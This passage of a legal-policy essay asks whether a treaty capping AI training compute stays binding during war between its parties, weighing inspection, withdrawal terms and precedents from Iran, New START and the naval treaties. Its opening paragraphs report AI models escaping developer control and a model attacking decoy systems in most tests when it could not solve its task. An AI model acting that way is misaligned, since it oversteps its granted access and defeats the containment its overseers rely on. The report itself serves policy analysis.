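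OpenAI responded to the danger partly by pausing certain frontier training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the developments that had made stronger safeguards more urgent. The pauses were short and voluntary, and OpenAI resumed the work once it had met its new security requirements. But prosecutors could fairly say that a leading developer with strong commercial reasons to continue had judged it safer to stop for a while.

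Counsel for the developer could reply with figures from the same company. After the breach, OpenAI built simulated tests with decoy systems to see whether a model would attack its surroundings when it could not solve its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its released products, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did. OpenAI also believes that those safeguards would have prevented the July incident. If all this is right, the danger comes more from careless training and weak containment than from the size of the training run, and a cap on FLOP is a crude way to reduce it.

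That reply would help a careful laboratory more than it would help this defendant. The developer in A trained without authorisation, so no inspector or technical body had looked at its safeguards before the run. Good behaviour in a simulation is also weak evidence of how a model would behave on a real network during a war.

### What a judge would have to find

The two sides could agree on nearly all of this evidence, including that frontier models have military uses and that some have escaped their developers' control. They disagree over whether A, with the controls it actually has, would be safer in this war with a model above the cap than without one. If A can control such a model, the cap denies it something it may badly need. If it cannot, the cap prevents A from harming itself, and complying with the treaty also helps the war effort.

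Under the MIRI text, existing models stay in use, so part of the answer depends on what A already has. If the treaty took effect after September 2026, a state that had Astra could keep using it throughout the war. The best available evidence of military value would then be about a capability that A had never given up. The cap would withhold only the next generation of models. Scher and colleagues chose to limit FLOP because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and a witness for A's army would have the same difficulty explaining why it needed a model that did not yet exist.

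A judge who could not decide whether the cap was compatible with war would probably have to enforce it. Cardozo's standard keeps a compatible provision in force "unless expressly terminated", and he wanted courts to be cautious about displacing treaties on their own authority, so whoever claims that war has displaced a provision should have to show that the two are incompatible. A criminal trial complicates this because the prosecution has to prove its case, and a judge may hesitate to convict someone of exceeding a limit when it is so unclear whether the limit survived. The judge might also look to the government for guidance because the question is largely military.

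The developer might still be convicted even if the court found that A needed larger models. A court that refuses to enforce the cap only as far as the war requires could exempt training runs that the government conducts or commissions and leave the cap in place for everyone else. The war would not require the court to acquit a developer that had built a model to sell advertising. A developer that had built one to defend A's networks and given it to the army the following week would have a much better argument, although its failure to ask the army first might still count against it.

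The obvious drawback of splitting the cap in this way is that B will probably exceed it once A's government does. Article IV applies to the party itself as well as to companies in its territory, and B has little reason to care which of them trained a model that A's army is using. A's private developers would then be complying with a cap that no longer restrained the enemy. Their compliance might still reduce the risk of an accident and benefit neutral C, but it could no longer be justified by reciprocity.

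### Deployment

If the prosecutors also charged the developer with deploying its model, Cardozo's approach would require the court to consider the deployment limit separately, and the answer could well be different.

Under the MIRI text, the charge might fail for reasons unrelated to the war. The text bans only superintelligence, and its presumption about unauthorised development concerns the developer's aim, not what the finished model can do. Prosecutors would need to show that this model could destroy humanity. If they did, the court would easily find the ban compatible with war, because running such a system would endanger A at least as much as B. A government close to defeat might take that risk, but a court should not assume so before the government had acted.

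Miotti's wider ban is much harder to reconcile with a war. Because it covers military use and existing models, A would have to switch off tools that its forces had already tested and perhaps come to depend on. Its army could show a court measured results from those tools, whereas in the dispute over training it could offer only forecasts. If B's hackers were inside A's networks, a ban that stopped A from using an Astra-class model to find and fix the vulnerabilities would plainly conflict with the nation's safety.

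A deployment limit is also easier to suspend temporarily than a training cap. The Institut de Droit International allowed belligerents to depart from a treaty only for as long as the war required. An operator can turn a model off when peace returns, but a model trained while a cap was suspended still exists afterwards. A judge who took the time limit seriously might therefore be more willing to relax a ban on use than a ban on training.

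This advantage depends on who gets the model. The army can shut down a system that it runs on its own closed network. But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can copy them, and no one can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues exempted existing models partly for this reason. A court could reasonably find that the war excused the army's use of the model but not the developer's public release of it.

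The court could also examine the safeguards on a finished model. OpenAI planned to release Astra with monitoring that stops activity that looks unauthorised, and to open its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first. Similar precautions in A would make it easier for the court to find that using the model was safe. But a military user would want some of them turned off. Astra refused 91.5% of requests when OpenAI tested attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, and an army planning a cyberattack would regard most of those refusals as faults.

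### Smaller limits and research

An army might first ask a court to relax the MIRI draft's lower limit, which caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP. Adapting a working model is quicker than building a new one, and the army could say exactly what it wanted the extra training for, such as finding flaws in a particular system that A relies on. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about a quarter of an hour. An exception for defensive work of this kind would be narrow enough to suit Cardozo's approach. It would also be hard to police, since a model needs much the same skills to find flaws in A's systems as in B's.

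A court might treat the two bans in Article VIII, on research, differently. The article forbids the parties to carry out prohibited research, which may include work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. It also forbids them to share such research, including by publishing or teaching it. A country at war would normally want to keep its best methods from the enemy, so the ban on sharing fits A's wartime policy and a judge could easily enforce it. The ban on doing the research raises the same dispute as the training cap. A more efficient method would let A build stronger models without exceeding the cap, and A's army could argue that it needed the method even more if the court had upheld the cap.

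## Inspection and data exchange between enemies

Inspection would be harder to continue between enemies than any other part of an AI treaty. A training cap only requires people to refrain from something, while inspection brings a foreign official into a sensitive site and passes what the official learns to other governments, including one at war with the host. Justice Sutherland thought free crossing at Niagara had to stop in wartime because it would allow treasonable dealings with the enemy, even though the case before him involved two people who wanted to cross for work. An inspector sent by State B into State A would raise that concern more directly, because the inspector's job is to observe and report.

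Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because they think robust verification probably requires it. They list the risk of leaking sensitive information as a drawback of their plan, and that drawback would be much more serious in a war, when A's army might be using the same data centres.

Sutherland's reasoning covers two dangers, the enemy's presence and the enemy's knowledge. Methods for verifying an AI treaty pose these dangers to different degrees, so a judge who followed Cardozo would consider each method separately.

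### What each method sends across the line

Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed most of these methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assumed that governments wanted to cooperate, so we can only infer how each method would fare in a war.

Resident inspectors would count the chips in a data centre, set up security cameras and make sure that no declared chips left. Replacing B's inspector with one from neutral State C would keep the enemy out of the building, but B might still read the inspector's report if it went to a technical body serving all the parties. A would want that body to tell B only whether A was complying. Cameras could store their footage under seal at the site until the war ended, but B would then learn of any violation too late to respond.

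Challenge inspections are more dangerous for a country at war if the other side can choose the site. B could name a building where it suspected that A's air-defence staff worked, and A would have to admit inspectors or appear to be cheating. Neutral inspectors would not help much if B still chose the sites. An international body would have to screen the requests and reject any with no plausible connection to illegal training, but A might not trust it to do so.

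Access to training data requires no one to enter A, but it could reveal the most. The code and data behind a military model might show B what the model could do and how to fool it, and nobody can take back a copied file. Scher and Thiergart's alternative is for a verifier to repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust to keep it secret. C would be the obvious host. They call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order" even in peacetime, and during a war B's hackers would have strong reason to attack it.

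A chip registry reveals less. The data centre records what its chips have been doing and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A would have to share only totals with B, though B could still learn from them how much computing power A had and how heavily A was using it. An international body could keep the registry and publish only its conclusion. But unless someone checked the registry, B would have to trust A's records, and checking them would probably require inspectors or repeated runs.

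On-chip monitoring can estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. This avoids most of Sutherland's objection, since no one crosses the border and the method may reveal only a general location. However, an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its position. A more ambitious design pairs each chip with a secure processor that can save copies of the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. Both sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. A's army would worry that B might find a way to control those processors, and neutral staff could do little about a flaw in the hardware.

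Limiting the connections between groups of chips is simpler. Each group could exchange enough data with the outside to answer users' questions, but too little to join a large training run efficiently. This would send almost nothing to B, although someone would have to check periodically that the limits were still in place. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably make this work with minor changes to existing technology, while most of the other methods they surveyed needed years of research first.

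A state can use satellites and other intelligence it gathers for itself, which arms-control treaties call national technical means, without access to the other side's territory. A court would have nothing to order unless the treaty also forbade the parties to hide things from satellites, and a judge would be very reluctant to stop an army from using camouflage. But satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are calculating. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many sites train a model together.

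### Iran after the June 2025 strikes

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a recent example of inspection during a war. The agency checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A safeguards agreement linked to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1974, requires Iran to admit the agency's inspectors. Governments and the agency, not courts, made the decisions in this dispute.

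The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025 and that the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all inspectors for their safety. The IAEA (2025) reported that Iran's president signed a law on 2 July suspending cooperation until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reported that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said the next day that Iran remained committed to the NPT and the safeguards agreement.

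In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) said that by 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected. The next day the agency's Board of Governors adopted a resolution requesting regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped work a second time. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported in June that inspections were expected to go ahead after a memorandum on ending the war. Iran says the United States resumed its attacks within weeks. As of mid-November, inspectors had entered only one facility since the February attacks, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

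Iran's stated legal grounds changed over this period. In December 2025 a spokesman for its atomic energy organisation, quoted in *Safeguards in wartime situation* (2025), said that the agreement "was not designed for wartime situations". Iran told the IAEA in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and inconsistent with its essential security. This security argument is close to Cardozo's question about the safety of the nation, although Iran was defending its position to an international body, not a judge.

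In September 2026 Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Najafi, relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on impossibility of performance and fundamental changes of circumstances (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to perform them. By November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, he was claiming that Iran had a legal right to suspend them but had not yet used it. He said Iran would consider each request for access individually.

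The IAEA's Board and the Western powers reject all of this. A 2026 Board resolution states that Iran cannot suspend the agreement unilaterally, and the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with its allies, rules out suspension "under any circumstances". In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported.

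Iran's claim of impossibility is weakest for the sites that were not bombed. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that escaped the June 2025 attacks, and Iran has shown at Bushehr that it can admit inspectors while the conflict continues. Its security argument is stronger. Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026), suspected that the agency wanted to see the damaged sites to assess "the effectiveness of American weaponry". Whatever the agency's motive, a detailed report on a bombed plant would help whoever bombed it. Similarly, if B had attacked one of A's data centres, B could learn from an inspection which chips still worked.

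Iran remained suspicious of inspectors even though they worked for an international body. In November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that Iran complained the reward could lead inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that inspectors would try to protect confidential information. An AI inspector from C might be similarly tempted if B offered a reward for details of A's military models.

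Neutral inspectors may also decide not to come. Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), circulated in June, emphasised that the IAEA had withdrawn its own staff before Iran restricted access. It added that no established safeguards procedure existed for attacked facilities. *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported in August that Iran's atomic chief was refusing access to the damaged sites until such a procedure existed. The MIRI draft has no procedure for attacked data centres either. A court in A could order an operator to admit inspectors, but it could not compel inspectors from C to travel there during air raids.

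### New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is a closer match for an AI cap because it combined a numerical limit with a system for checking compliance. Each country could deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States wanted to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from making equivalent visits.

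On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russia's strategic bomber bases and now wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites. Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach and cited a fundamental change of circumstances. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. These were also acts of governments, not court rulings. The United States and Russia were not formally at war with each other, so the episode does not show how war between the parties would affect the treaty.

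Russia stopped the inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the warhead limit. The US State Department later assessed that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number of warheads for parts of 2024, but the United States could no longer send inspectors to check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Whether the cap can stand without inspection

Russia's position implied that a numerical limit can outlast the inspections that verify it. Counsel for the developer in A would argue that an AI treaty is different and that its cap lapsed with the inspections. Counsel could cite the preamble, which says the agreement's stability relies on verification, and Scher and colleagues, who call verification "a key part of the agreement" because the parties do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues predict that the United States and China would each assume the other was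 hiding chips.

The case of Iran's uranium supports counsel's point about how much a treaty can lose when it loses its inspectors. In February 2026 the IAEA used commercial satellite images to observe regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what was in the vehicles. In November it still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% were, or what state they were in. B could break the training cap in far less time, since a large enough cluster could match the developer's run in under two weeks.

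Prosecutors would answer that A can check on B in several ways besides sending inspectors. Scher and colleagues also expect states to use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers, records of chip sales and measurements of power consumption. A would probably spy on B more during a war than before it. Prosecutors could add that this case concerns a developer in A, whose compliance A's own regulator can check without B's help. The cap would therefore still work inside A after B's inspectors had gone, although A would be less sure that B was complying.

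The prosecution has the better argument as long as A still has some reliable way to check on B. Cardozo's provision-by-provision method would let a court suspend visits by enemy inspectors but keep the cap in force, particularly if a neutral body still received chip registries or location reports from both countries. If A had only satellites left, the cap would no longer be the bargain A accepted, and a court should be willing to treat the cap and inspection as a single scheme. The International Law Commission's stricter test for separating treaty clauses would probably lead to the same result more readily. New START does not help the prosecution much, because Russia chose to keep to the limit and no judge decided whether it had to.

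The MIRI draft's approval rule for mid-sized training runs depends on inspectors much more directly, because both the United States and China must sign off. If those two countries were A and B, a court in A that excused operators from admitting B's inspectors would also have to either drop the requirement for B's approval or suspend the whole rule. Dropping B's approval would be the smaller change and would still let the treaty's technical body monitor the runs.

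### The operator's refusal

The data-centre operator that turned away the inspectors from B and C should win its case over B's inspector. Making a company show an enemy official around its computing facilities conflicts with the war more directly than letting Cook and Danelon cross at Niagara would have. The regulator could reply that it never withdrew the rules, but it may simply not have got round to changing them. The court should not order the operator to admit B's inspector unless A's government clearly says it wants this, perhaps because B is admitting A's inspectors in return.

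The inspector from neutral C has a much better claim, because A is still bound by its promises to C and by its own implementing statute. The operator could still object that C's inspector might send information to a technical body that shares it with B. The court could largely answer that objection by limiting what the operator must show. The inspector could count the chips and confirm that none of them was part of a forbidden run, while the operator withheld the contents of military work and any evidence of damage from B's attacks.

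How much the operator may withhold should depend on the site. Iran has admitted inspectors to Bushehr, a power plant that runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, but not to its bombed enrichment plants. A court could similarly require nearly full access to a data centre that serves hospitals and much less to one that helps the air force choose targets. If C's inspector could not verify anything useful under those restrictions, the court would have to excuse the operator from that visit.

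The operator may still have committed an offence by turning both inspectors away. It could have refused only B's inspector. Unless it offered to admit C's, the war does not excuse the whole refusal. A court might impose only a small penalty, since the two inspectors arrived together and the operator had to decide at the gate. If the treaty's technical body had insisted that they go in together or not at all, the operator could not have admitted C's inspector alone, and the regulator's claim over that visit should fail.

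## What judges would infer from a treaty silent on war

If the evidence about military need and verification left a judge in State A undecided, the parties' intention might decide the case. Judges in the older cases had to construct that intention themselves, as the Court of Chancery did in *Sutton*. A judge reading the MIRI draft would have more evidence of intention, because its terms cover duration and withdrawal and its preamble describes the danger the parties want to avoid. Earlier arms treaties would also show how negotiators dealt with war when they chose to mention it.

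### Unlimited duration

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is "of unlimited duration" under Article XV, and the sister version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same wording. Prosecutors would present this as a sign that the parties wanted the limits to outlast any quarrel between them.

*Karnuth* weighs against inferring from the word "permanent" that a treaty survives war. Article XXVIII of the Jay Treaty declared the first ten articles "permanent" and limited nearly all the others to twelve years. The article on free crossing was one of the ten, but Justice Sutherland, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the War of 1812 had ended it. He explained that "permanent" meant only that those articles had no fixed term, and was not a synonym for "perpetual" or "everlasting". The article on land was also one of the ten, and it survived, so the word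 cannot have determined whether either article did.

"Unlimited duration" is weaker still, since on its face it means only that the treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their commentary that such agreements do not necessarily last forever. One of their examples is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance. A court would not have to follow a commentary by private researchers, but states that adopted their wording would have had little reason to read more into the phrase.

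Prosecutors could reply that "permanent" had an obvious purpose in the Jay Treaty, to separate the first ten articles from those with a time limit. Every article of the AI draft has unlimited duration, so the phrase must have some other purpose there. Scher and colleagues want the halt to continue, possibly for decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how such treaties should end, lists conditions they have proposed for lifting the halt. These include a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence with human aims work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. None of them depends on whether the parties are at peace. Military rivals that plan for decades of restraint should expect that they might go to war before it ends.

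Even if the judge accepted all this, the developer might still not be convicted. In *New Haven*, Justice Washington said that war at most suspends a permanent treaty, and a suspension would be enough for the developer's defense. Prosecutors would do better to rely on *Sutton*, where the court thought the protection did not depend on peace.

Finke would have the treaty end after five years unless the parties had agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or had chosen to extend it by two years. A fixed term would weaken the argument that the parties wanted the limits to last whatever happened. But holding A to the cap throughout a war would also be more reasonable if A had accepted a short restraint with a known end.

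### The right to withdraw

Both versions of Article XV let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the other parties ensure that it cannot train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes moving its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places that the treaty's governing bodies approve, or permanently disabling them. A state that has left can still face Protective Actions, including military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

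The withdrawal terms probably give the prosecution its best argument from the text. A state that withdraws because of an AI emergency has to wait a year and give up its hardware. If war lifted the cap at once, a state fighting over a border could keep all its chips and train whatever it liked. The parties are unlikely to have made lawful withdrawal so burdensome while intending to let any state escape the cap by going to war. Scher and colleagues explain that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because if one state left to race for superintelligence, others might follow.

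Counsel for the developer would emphasise the words "supreme interests". The state itself decides whether events have jeopardised them, which suggests that the parties put national survival ahead of the treaty. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, under a clause with the same wording. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered developing ways to protect Americans from future missile attacks. But the United States did not claim that a threat to its security was enough to release it from the treaty without using the withdrawal clause. The example therefore supports both the view that a state may put its defence first and the view that it should follow the agreed procedure when it does.

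The words "related to the subject matter" are just as ambiguous. A border war has no obvious connection with AI, so counsel could argue that Article XV does not cover such a war and is not evidence that the parties ruled out suspending the limits during one. Prosecutors would answer that the words limit the reasons for leaving, and that a border war is not one of them. Counsel could reply that withdrawal permanently ends a state's obligations to every party, while suspension only pauses them, so a rule about withdrawal need not determine whether a state may suspend.

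The length of the notice period also affects what a judge would infer. Finke recommends four months, imagining a state outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when it began could be free of the limits by the time it finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that an earlier study examined.

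Even if A had given notice on the first day of the war, neither a four-month nor a twelve-month notice period would have ended by the time the developer trained its model. But a judge would probably find it easier to hold A to four months than to twelve. If negotiators had chosen four months with a military or technological emergency in mind, they would have considered how quickly a state might need to escape the limits, and a court should hesitate to add a faster way out. Twelve months is so long in a war that the judge might suspect the parties were thinking only of peacetime. But Finke's reasoning does not fully cover a war between members, because B already has data centres and could exceed the cap within days.

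A government that needed larger models could also ask for an amendment. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can change the treaty by consensus, and the treaty's technical body can revise the thresholds unless the Council vetoes the revision. If A and B had no seats on the Council, A could ask it to raise the cap during the war. That procedure would make an unwritten right to ignore the cap less plausible. In a war between the United States and China, each could block any amendment the other wanted, so neither could rely on the procedure, and counsel could argue that the parties never meant it to work in such a war.

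### The danger in the preamble

The preamble to the MIRI draft opens with the prospect that superintelligence would lead to "the deaths of all people", then states the parties' conviction that the treaty's measures will reduce the chance of human extinction. War between A and B does not remove this danger and probably increases it. Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which cites the devastation of a nuclear war and the need to make every effort to avert one. A promise that stopped binding states once they were at war would do little for that purpose.

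The preamble also helps prosecutors distinguish *Karnuth*. Sutherland tied free crossing to trust between the two countries, and he doubted that peace would necessarily restore that trust after a war. The AI draft is written for rivals who expect each other to cheat, so the parties cannot have thought that the cap depended on friendship. War between them is therefore a weaker reason to think that they wanted the treaty to stop.

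Counsel could accept the preamble but argue that it doesn't show that the states meant the cap on ordinary training runs to apply in war. The ban on superintelligence follows directly from a fear of extinction, but the cap is a precaution, set low because of uncertainty about which runs would be dangerous. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the cap, and the MIRI draft would let people keep using it. Counsel would ask why states that tolerated such models in peacetime would have risked losing a war to avoid making more of them. But the developer's run was about twenty times larger than gpt-oss-120B's, which puts it in the range where the drafters' uncertainty matters most.

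The parties may also have signed for different reasons. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would reduce unemployment, misuse and tension between states, and that governments might support it without worrying about superintelligence. For Finke, mixed motives make it hard to decide when a treaty should end, and a judge would face the same difficulty. If A joined mainly to keep relations with B stable, the war has defeated that aim. If it joined to protect workers' jobs, it might care less about them during a war. The judge has a reason to rank preventing extinction above the other motives, because the parties mentioned it in the preamble and left most of the others out.

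### Suspension in the naval treaties

The powers that limited their navies between the world wars did include war clauses. Article XXII of the Washington Naval Treaty, whose official text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), let a party at war suspend its obligations for the period of hostilities if the war "in its opinion" affected its naval defence. The party first had to tell the others that the emergency required it. The remaining parties then had to consult about changing the treaty among themselves. If they could not agree, any of them could suspend its obligations too. When hostilities ended, all the parties were to hold a conference to consider changes.

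Two articles continued to bind a party that used this right. Article XIII prohibited turning ships marked for scrapping back into warships, and Article XVII prohibited a party at war from seizing for its own navy a warship that it was building for another country. The negotiators therefore kept a rule that protected what the parties had already given up, and another that applied only in war.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), which the United States, France, Britain and several Commonwealth governments signed in London, gave parties at war more freedom. Article 24 allowed a party at war to suspend "any or all" of its obligations if it considered that its naval defence required this. It had to notify the others promptly and specify which obligations it was suspending. Once peace returned, the parties had to consult about a date before the suspended obligations resumed.

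Britain used the clause on 3 September 1939, the day it went to war with Germany, in a note suspending all of its obligations under the treaty (US State Department, 1939). France did the same on 10 September, according to a telegram from Bullitt, the American ambassador in Paris (*500.A15A5/962*, 1939). By 21 September, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India had also suspended their obligations, according to a telegram to Bullitt from Hull, the US Secretary of State (*500.A15A5/961a*). Hull asked Bullitt to consult the French, as Article 24 required, but told him in the same message that the United States intended to suspend its own obligations. The United States was still neutral when Hull gave formal notice by telegram on 2 October (*500.A15A5/965a*, 1939).

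The naval limits were suspended within a month, even for a party that was not fighting. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1942, and the war outlasted it, so suspending the limits ended them in practice. The same could easily happen to a five-year AI treaty like the one Finke proposes. He also suggests that a treaty might do better without a withdrawal clause if no outside state could catch up, and bases this partly on the Washington treaty's relative success. But that treaty allowed suspension in wartime and termination on two years' notice, so it is a poor example of a treaty without an exit.

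The naval treaties seem at first to help the prosecution. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent, so anyone working from their draft could have found and copied its war clause, Article XXII. Prosecutors could add that the naval powers would have had little reason to write war clauses if war automatically suspended arms limits.

But the clauses did more than cover war between the parties. In 1939 Britain was fighting Germany, which had not signed the 1936 treaty. The old rules on treaties between enemies, whatever they were, could not have released Britain from its promises to France and the United States, so it needed Article 24. The clauses also settled how to give notice and what the other parties could do. Negotiators could have wanted these provisions even if they assumed that war between two parties would automatically suspend the limits between them.

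Counsel for the developer would argue that the naval treaties show what states normally expect of arms limits in wartime. The 1936 treaty is awkward evidence for that, because under Article 29 none of its provisions is a precedent for a future treaty. The naval treaties also had different purposes from the AI treaty. The Washington preamble refers to "the maintenance of the general peace" and to reducing the burdens of competition in armaments. Once war breaks out, there is no peace between the belligerents to maintain and saving money on battleships matters less, but the danger described in the AI treaty's preamble would remain.

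### "Never under any circumstances"

Other arms treaties have wording that suggests the opposite. Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* quotes Article 1 of the 1997 Mine Ban Convention, which binds each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same phrase, and the Biological Weapons Convention has "never in any circumstances".

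In July 2025, during its war with Russia, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Russia had never joined the convention and was using mines against Ukraine, and Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) attributes the decision to a wish for reciprocity. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that Ukraine relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances that Iran later invoked over nuclear inspections. Human Rights Watch replied that, under Article 73, the Vienna Convention does not cover armed conflict. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) made the same objection and argued that the mine treaty's phrase "under any circumstances" independently rules out suspension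 in wartime.

Austria, Belgium, Norway and Switzerland sent formal objections, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the parties met in Geneva in late 2025 and concluded that the convention does not permit suspension and applies during armed conflict. Governments made this decision, but a court would probably give weight to how the parties understood their own treaty.

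The mine treaty also limits withdrawal in wartime. JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025) quotes Article 20(3), under which withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a party that is in an armed conflict at that point stays bound until the conflict ends. Finke notes a similar rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with twelve months' notice. The AI draft also requires twelve months' notice but has no such rule for armed conflict, so if A gave notice on the first day of a war that lasted more than a year, it could leave the treaty before the war ended.

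Counsel could rely heavily on the treaty's silence about war. Scher and colleagues took the phrase "unlimited duration" and parts of their inspection and dispute system from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not the phrase "never under any circumstances". Their Article I bans the development of superintelligence "by any means", which more naturally refers to methods than to circumstances. Article IV, which caps training, has no comparable phrase. Counsel would argue that if the parties had wanted the cap to bind them during a war, they would have copied "never under any circumstances" too.

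Even the stronger phrase might not have guaranteed that the obligation would survive war. The Jay Treaty provided for free crossing "at all times", and Sutherland quoted those words but did not discuss them before holding that war had ended the right. A ban on mines or a training cap is different because a state can obey it without admitting an enemy. A drafter who wanted certainty would still mention war by name.

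### What to make of the silence

Both sides can therefore point to words the negotiators could have used but did not. Prosecutors would say the parties left out a clause like Article XXII of the Washington treaty because they wanted no right to suspend. The developer's counsel would say they left out "never under any circumstances" because they assumed war would suspend the limits as usual. Neither argument proves much without evidence that the negotiators considered wartime suspension.

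Prosecutors could argue by analogy with Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes. Under that article, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for withdrawal or termination unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Prosecutors could argue that a court should treat silence about suspension in the same way. They could not apply the article directly, because the MIRI draft does provide for withdrawal and, if Human Rights Watch is right, the Vienna Convention does not cover armed conflict. Because of the article's exceptions, the judge would also still have to consider the parties' intention and the nature of the treaty.

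Conduct after the war began would not necessarily help either. The workers in *Karnuth* argued that continued border crossings at Niagara after the War of 1812 showed that the treaty right had survived or revived. Sutherland attributed the crossings to American policy, which until recently had admitted nearly everyone, with or without a treaty. Similarly, if most of A's laboratories stayed below the cap during the war, that would not show that A still considered itself bound to B. The laboratories might have been obeying A's implementing statute or worrying about losing control of a model.

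The rest of the treaty is better evidence than its silence on war. Article XV makes withdrawal slow and very burdensome, and the preamble describes a danger that continues in wartime. Article XII was written on the assumption that some parties will use force against others and that the treaty will survive it. Together, these passages give the prosecution a moderate advantage on the training cap. A judge who already doubted that the war required larger models could rely on them, but they would not outweigh clear proof that A needed such models to defend itself.

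Judges would draw a different inference about inspection. Article X requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, without filtering or withholding any. In a war between those two countries, each would get the other's declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Few judges would believe that the parties intended this, whatever they intended for the cap. The same article requires both the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection to approve the inspection team. That rule suits a tense peace, and it would also let the inspected state reject enemy inspectors during a war without ending inspection altogether.

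### Two sample clauses

Negotiators could spare a judge most of this with a few sentences. A clause that preserved the limits might read:

> Articles IV, V and VIII bind each Party under all circumstances, including armed conflict between Parties. No Party may suspend them because of armed conflict. If a withdrawing Party is engaged in armed conflict when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect when the conflict ends. During armed conflict between Parties, only inspectors from Parties outside the conflict may enter the territory of the belligerents.

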